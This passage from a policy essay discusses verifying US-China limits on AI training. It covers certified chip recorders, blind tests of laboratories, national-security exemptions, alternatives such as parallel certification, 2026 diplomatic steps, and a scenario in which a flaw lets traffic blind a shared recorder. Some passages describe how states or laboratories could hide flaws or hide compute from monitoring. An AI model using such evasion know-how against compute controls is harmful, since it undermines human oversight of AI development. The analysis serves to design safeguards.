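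The laboratories then compare their findings. A laboratory that objects to the recorder has to demonstrate a problem that the others can reproduce. If no such objection remains open, the body issues the certificate. Deciding by majority vote would achieve little, because outvoting the Chinese laboratory would not make China rely on the recorder. But an objection should not block the certificate forever if nobody can reproduce the problem. The objecting state can still refuse to rely on the recorder, but it should then have to propose another.

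The laboratories would have a motive to hide flaws that the auditors in Gujarat lacked. If a laboratory finds a way to blind the recorder, its government may want to keep the method for itself. Using the same recorder in both countries makes hiding a flaw riskier, because the rival might find it too. The planted flaws also help, since a laboratory cannot tell them from real ones. If it withheld a random quarter of the flaws it found, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of reporting all ten planted flaws. But a clever laboratory would withhold only a rare and valuable flaw, and the blind tests would seldom catch that.

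Agreeing on the third country may also be hard. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 Lowy Institute article, argues that Australia could provide the verification. Australia has plenty of technical skill, but it is a close American ally, so China would probably object.

### Objections to the design

Every state will want to exempt some data centres on grounds of national security. States already reserve the right to refuse foreign certificates for secret systems, and no great power is likely to open every military computer to inspectors. Even a small exemption could be dangerous. If a state with a million AI chips exempted 5 percent of them, it would have 50,000 unmonitored chips, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs of 4,000 chips each. An agreement should therefore limit the number of chips a state can exempt and make each state declare its total.

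A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. Its technical body would adapt verification methods to each site's sensitivity. But if the body judged that no current method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means would confirm that they stayed off. A military would probably refuse this. The certificates would then cover only civilian computing, and other states would have to assume that the exempt chips might be used to break the rules.

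A rival also learns how to attack a chip by helping to evaluate it. A laboratory that spends six months trying to break a chip will know its weak points better than almost anyone, and concern about Russian code reviews led Congress to make suppliers disclose them. The parties can reduce the danger by jointly designing a small, separate device that contains the control functions but no commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

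They also suggest publishing the design and offering large prizes to anyone who finds an important flaw. Only the first person to report a flaw would win, which would encourage quick reporting. The prizes could rise with each new version, though an intelligence agency might still pay more for a flaw.

Even if the design is published, an agency that knows a secret way to extract a chip's keys will not demonstrate it in front of a rival, who could copy the method or learn to defend against it. The certificate can therefore show only that the device withstood the attacks both sides were willing to reveal.

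No laboratory can exclude a hidden circuit planted by a government with access to the chip factory, and the certificate should not claim otherwise. But the parties can avoid depending on any single device. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing two or three independently designed recorders side by side, one from the relying state, one from the operator's state and perhaps one from a third party. All of them would compute the same fingerprints, and a mismatch would alert everyone. Only the operator's recorder would copy the readable data. To falsify the record unnoticed, a government would have to corrupt every recorder in the same way. This works because correct recorders produce identical output. It is much less practical for AI chips, since running all the work three times would triple the cost.

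Evaluation will probably remain slower than AI development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that building the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy. Certifying mainly the parts that change slowly would help, and the body can inspect new AI chips more closely until it has finished evaluating them.

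The rules may also go out of date. If a new training method needed only a tenth of the computing, even a perfectly accurate counter would enforce a limit that no longer mattered. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that serve their purpose as a separate, difficult problem.

States may also start late. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can bring even rivals together quickly. The scenario in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise begins after a warning shot, an early incident that alarms governments. Governments might sign an agreement within weeks of such an incident, but NIAP needed one to two years to train a single validator. Specialists are also scarce. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a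 small group of engineers working on the technology. Laboratories should therefore begin the blind tests before any agreement exists.

Finally, a certificate may make a government careless. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a device has a flaw its owner knows how to exploit, and that an evaluation finds half of such flaws. A device that passes still has a 5.3 percent chance of having one. Suppose also that inspections and intelligence would expose 60 percent of any cheating, and that the owner cheats whenever it can. The chance of undetected cheating is then:

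- 4 percent with inspections and intelligence but no certificate
- 2.1 percent with all three
- 5.3 percent with the certificate alone

A government that stopped inspecting because it had a certificate would be worse off than if it had never had one. The agreement should therefore set the number of inspections separately, so that nobody can cite a certificate as a reason to reduce it.

### Three alternatives to a common certificate

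The United States and China could each certify the device for themselves, using the same design files, randomly drawn samples and machine-checkable proofs. Neither would have to accept the other's judgement, and China already relies on its own certification bodies at home. Mutual recognition would save little work if both countries insist on testing the device anyway.

Other countries would gain less. If 36 states each wanted their own evaluation, the vendor would have to go through 36 evaluations instead of three. A state could also fail a foreign device to protect its own industry, and nobody would have the authority to suspend the device everywhere if a flaw appeared.

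Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between allies' government AI safety institutes. It would certify each country's domestic rules for frontier AI, and states without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. By starting as a small group, allies could train evaluators and make their early mistakes among friends, as Britain and Norway did with warhead inspections.

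But access to chips may not attract China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he thinks China is probably many years behind. Allies would have written the profiles and chosen the laboratories by the time a rival joined, so the rival might see the agency as a tool of the alliance. A group of four or five states that included at least one pair of rivals would be harder to start, but it would test early whether rivals will accept the same certificates.

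States could do without a common certificate and rely on intelligence and inspections instead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should include. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests.

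States could limit an AI agreement to things they can check with satellites, spies, whistleblowers and visits. Inspectors do not need a certified recorder to see that a data centre has no power. But it is much harder to tell from outside whether a running data centre is keeping to a limit. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may also be unable to prove it to others without exposing the source. This approach therefore suits a complete halt better than detailed rules on how states may use their chips.

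Parallel certification is probably the most realistic start for the United States and China, because neither government has to trust the other's officials. The two countries would still need common blind tests for their laboratories and a joint procedure for handling flaws. Inspections should continue in any case.

### Proposals and official steps

Several proposals would model such a body on existing organisations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the IAEA, which can inspect only with its member states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone. A similar agency for AI would have the same limits. The paper also mentions a suggestion by Lennart Heim and colleagues to copy the Financial Action Task Force's peer reviews. These would not require a formal treaty, so states could begin sooner. But reviewers who visit for a few weeks are better at judging a country's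 laws than at finding hidden chips.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their call resembles Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The United States did not join the call, and without it such a body would have no authority over many of the companies it most needed to oversee.

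Washington and Beijing have taken smaller steps. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

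Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

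None of these announcements provides for inspections, shared laboratories or certificates. The incident channel comes closest to something a certification body would need. But public statements do not specify who will staff it, which incidents count or what either side must do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

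It also quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who suggests that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Blind tests for laboratories would fit that description well. A test device with planted flaws need not contain anyone's secrets, and each government would learn how good the other's evaluators are.

### A flaw in a recorder that both countries use

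Suppose the United States and China use the same certified recorder, in data centres with 600,000 AI chips in the United States and 200,000 in China. A laboratory in Singapore discovers that a certain pattern of traffic makes the recorder skip data while its log still looks complete. Under the nine rules, the next steps might look like this:

| Time | Who learns what | What happens |
|---|---|---|
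| At once | The certification body learns which device and which claim the flaw affects | The laboratory deposits a fingerprint of the attack method but keeps the method to itself |
| Within an hour | Both governments receive the same notice at the same moment | The body suspends the claim that the recorder's logs are complete |
| Within a day | Inspectors and site operators receive instructions | Inspectors add other checks, such as power readings and extra re-runs |
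| Day 2 | One laboratory from each side and the maker receive the method | The laboratories try to repeat the attack, and the maker starts on a fix |
| Day 3 | Both sides watch a demonstration, and other states that use the recorder receive a warning | If the attack works, large training runs stop wherever the extra checks are not enough |
| After the fix, or on day 90 at the latest | The public receives a full report | The report lists who knew what, and when |

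The laboratories have to receive the method late because it shows how to cheat. Many of them belong to governments, which will probably learn the method soon after their laboratories do. Inspectors need to be in place by then.

Telling the maker about a flaw first, as researchers often do with ordinary products, would also be unfair, because one government might well hear before the other. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. The American government has its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

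The suspension covers only one claim about one version of the recorder, and it applies in both countries at once. The recorder keeps running because an incomplete record is better than none, and the claim that it leaks no secrets still stands. The body also checks which other products contain the same software, so that nobody overlooks them the way Estonia's government overlooked its identity card. Every site that depended on the recorder keeps only a provisional certificate.

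Both governments could gain from delay. Suppose the extra checks would miss hidden work on a tenth of the chips. In three days, China could hide 1.44 million chip-hours, half the computing needed for a 30-day training run on 4,000 chips. In two weeks it could hide 6.7 million, enough for more than two such runs. The United States could hide three times as much, because it has three times as many chips. Either government could cause a delay by telling its laboratory to report that it could not repeat the attack. The maker might also want a delay, to protect its sales.

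A government that was behind in AI might also find false alarms useful. If an idle chip costs $2 an hour, stopping every chip would cost the American side $28.8 million a day and the Chinese side $9.6 million. The government that was behind might accept its own losses in order to impose losses on its rival.

For both reasons, the decision on day 3 should depend on the demonstration, not on agreement between the governments. The Singapore laboratory attacks a recorder from the body's own stock while both sides watch. If the attack works, the stop begins even if one government objects. If it fails, the suspension ends, and the laboratory may not take part again until it passes new blind tests.

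The longest delay could occur before anyone reports the flaw. If an American or Chinese laboratory had found it first, its government might have exploited it for years. The body therefore cannot assume the recorder's old logs are accurate and has to compare them with other evidence, such as power readings and the operators' sealed records.

An urgent fix is a good opportunity to insert a back door, so laboratories from both sides compare the old code with the new and compile the new code themselves. Both governments then sign the result, and inspectors check a random sample of updated recorders before the body restores the certificate. If one government refuses to sign, the restrictions stay in place in both countries, which is a heavier burden on the side with more chips.

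Washington and Beijing could use their new incident channel to send the first notice. But Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving AI models, so a faulty recorder might not count as one.
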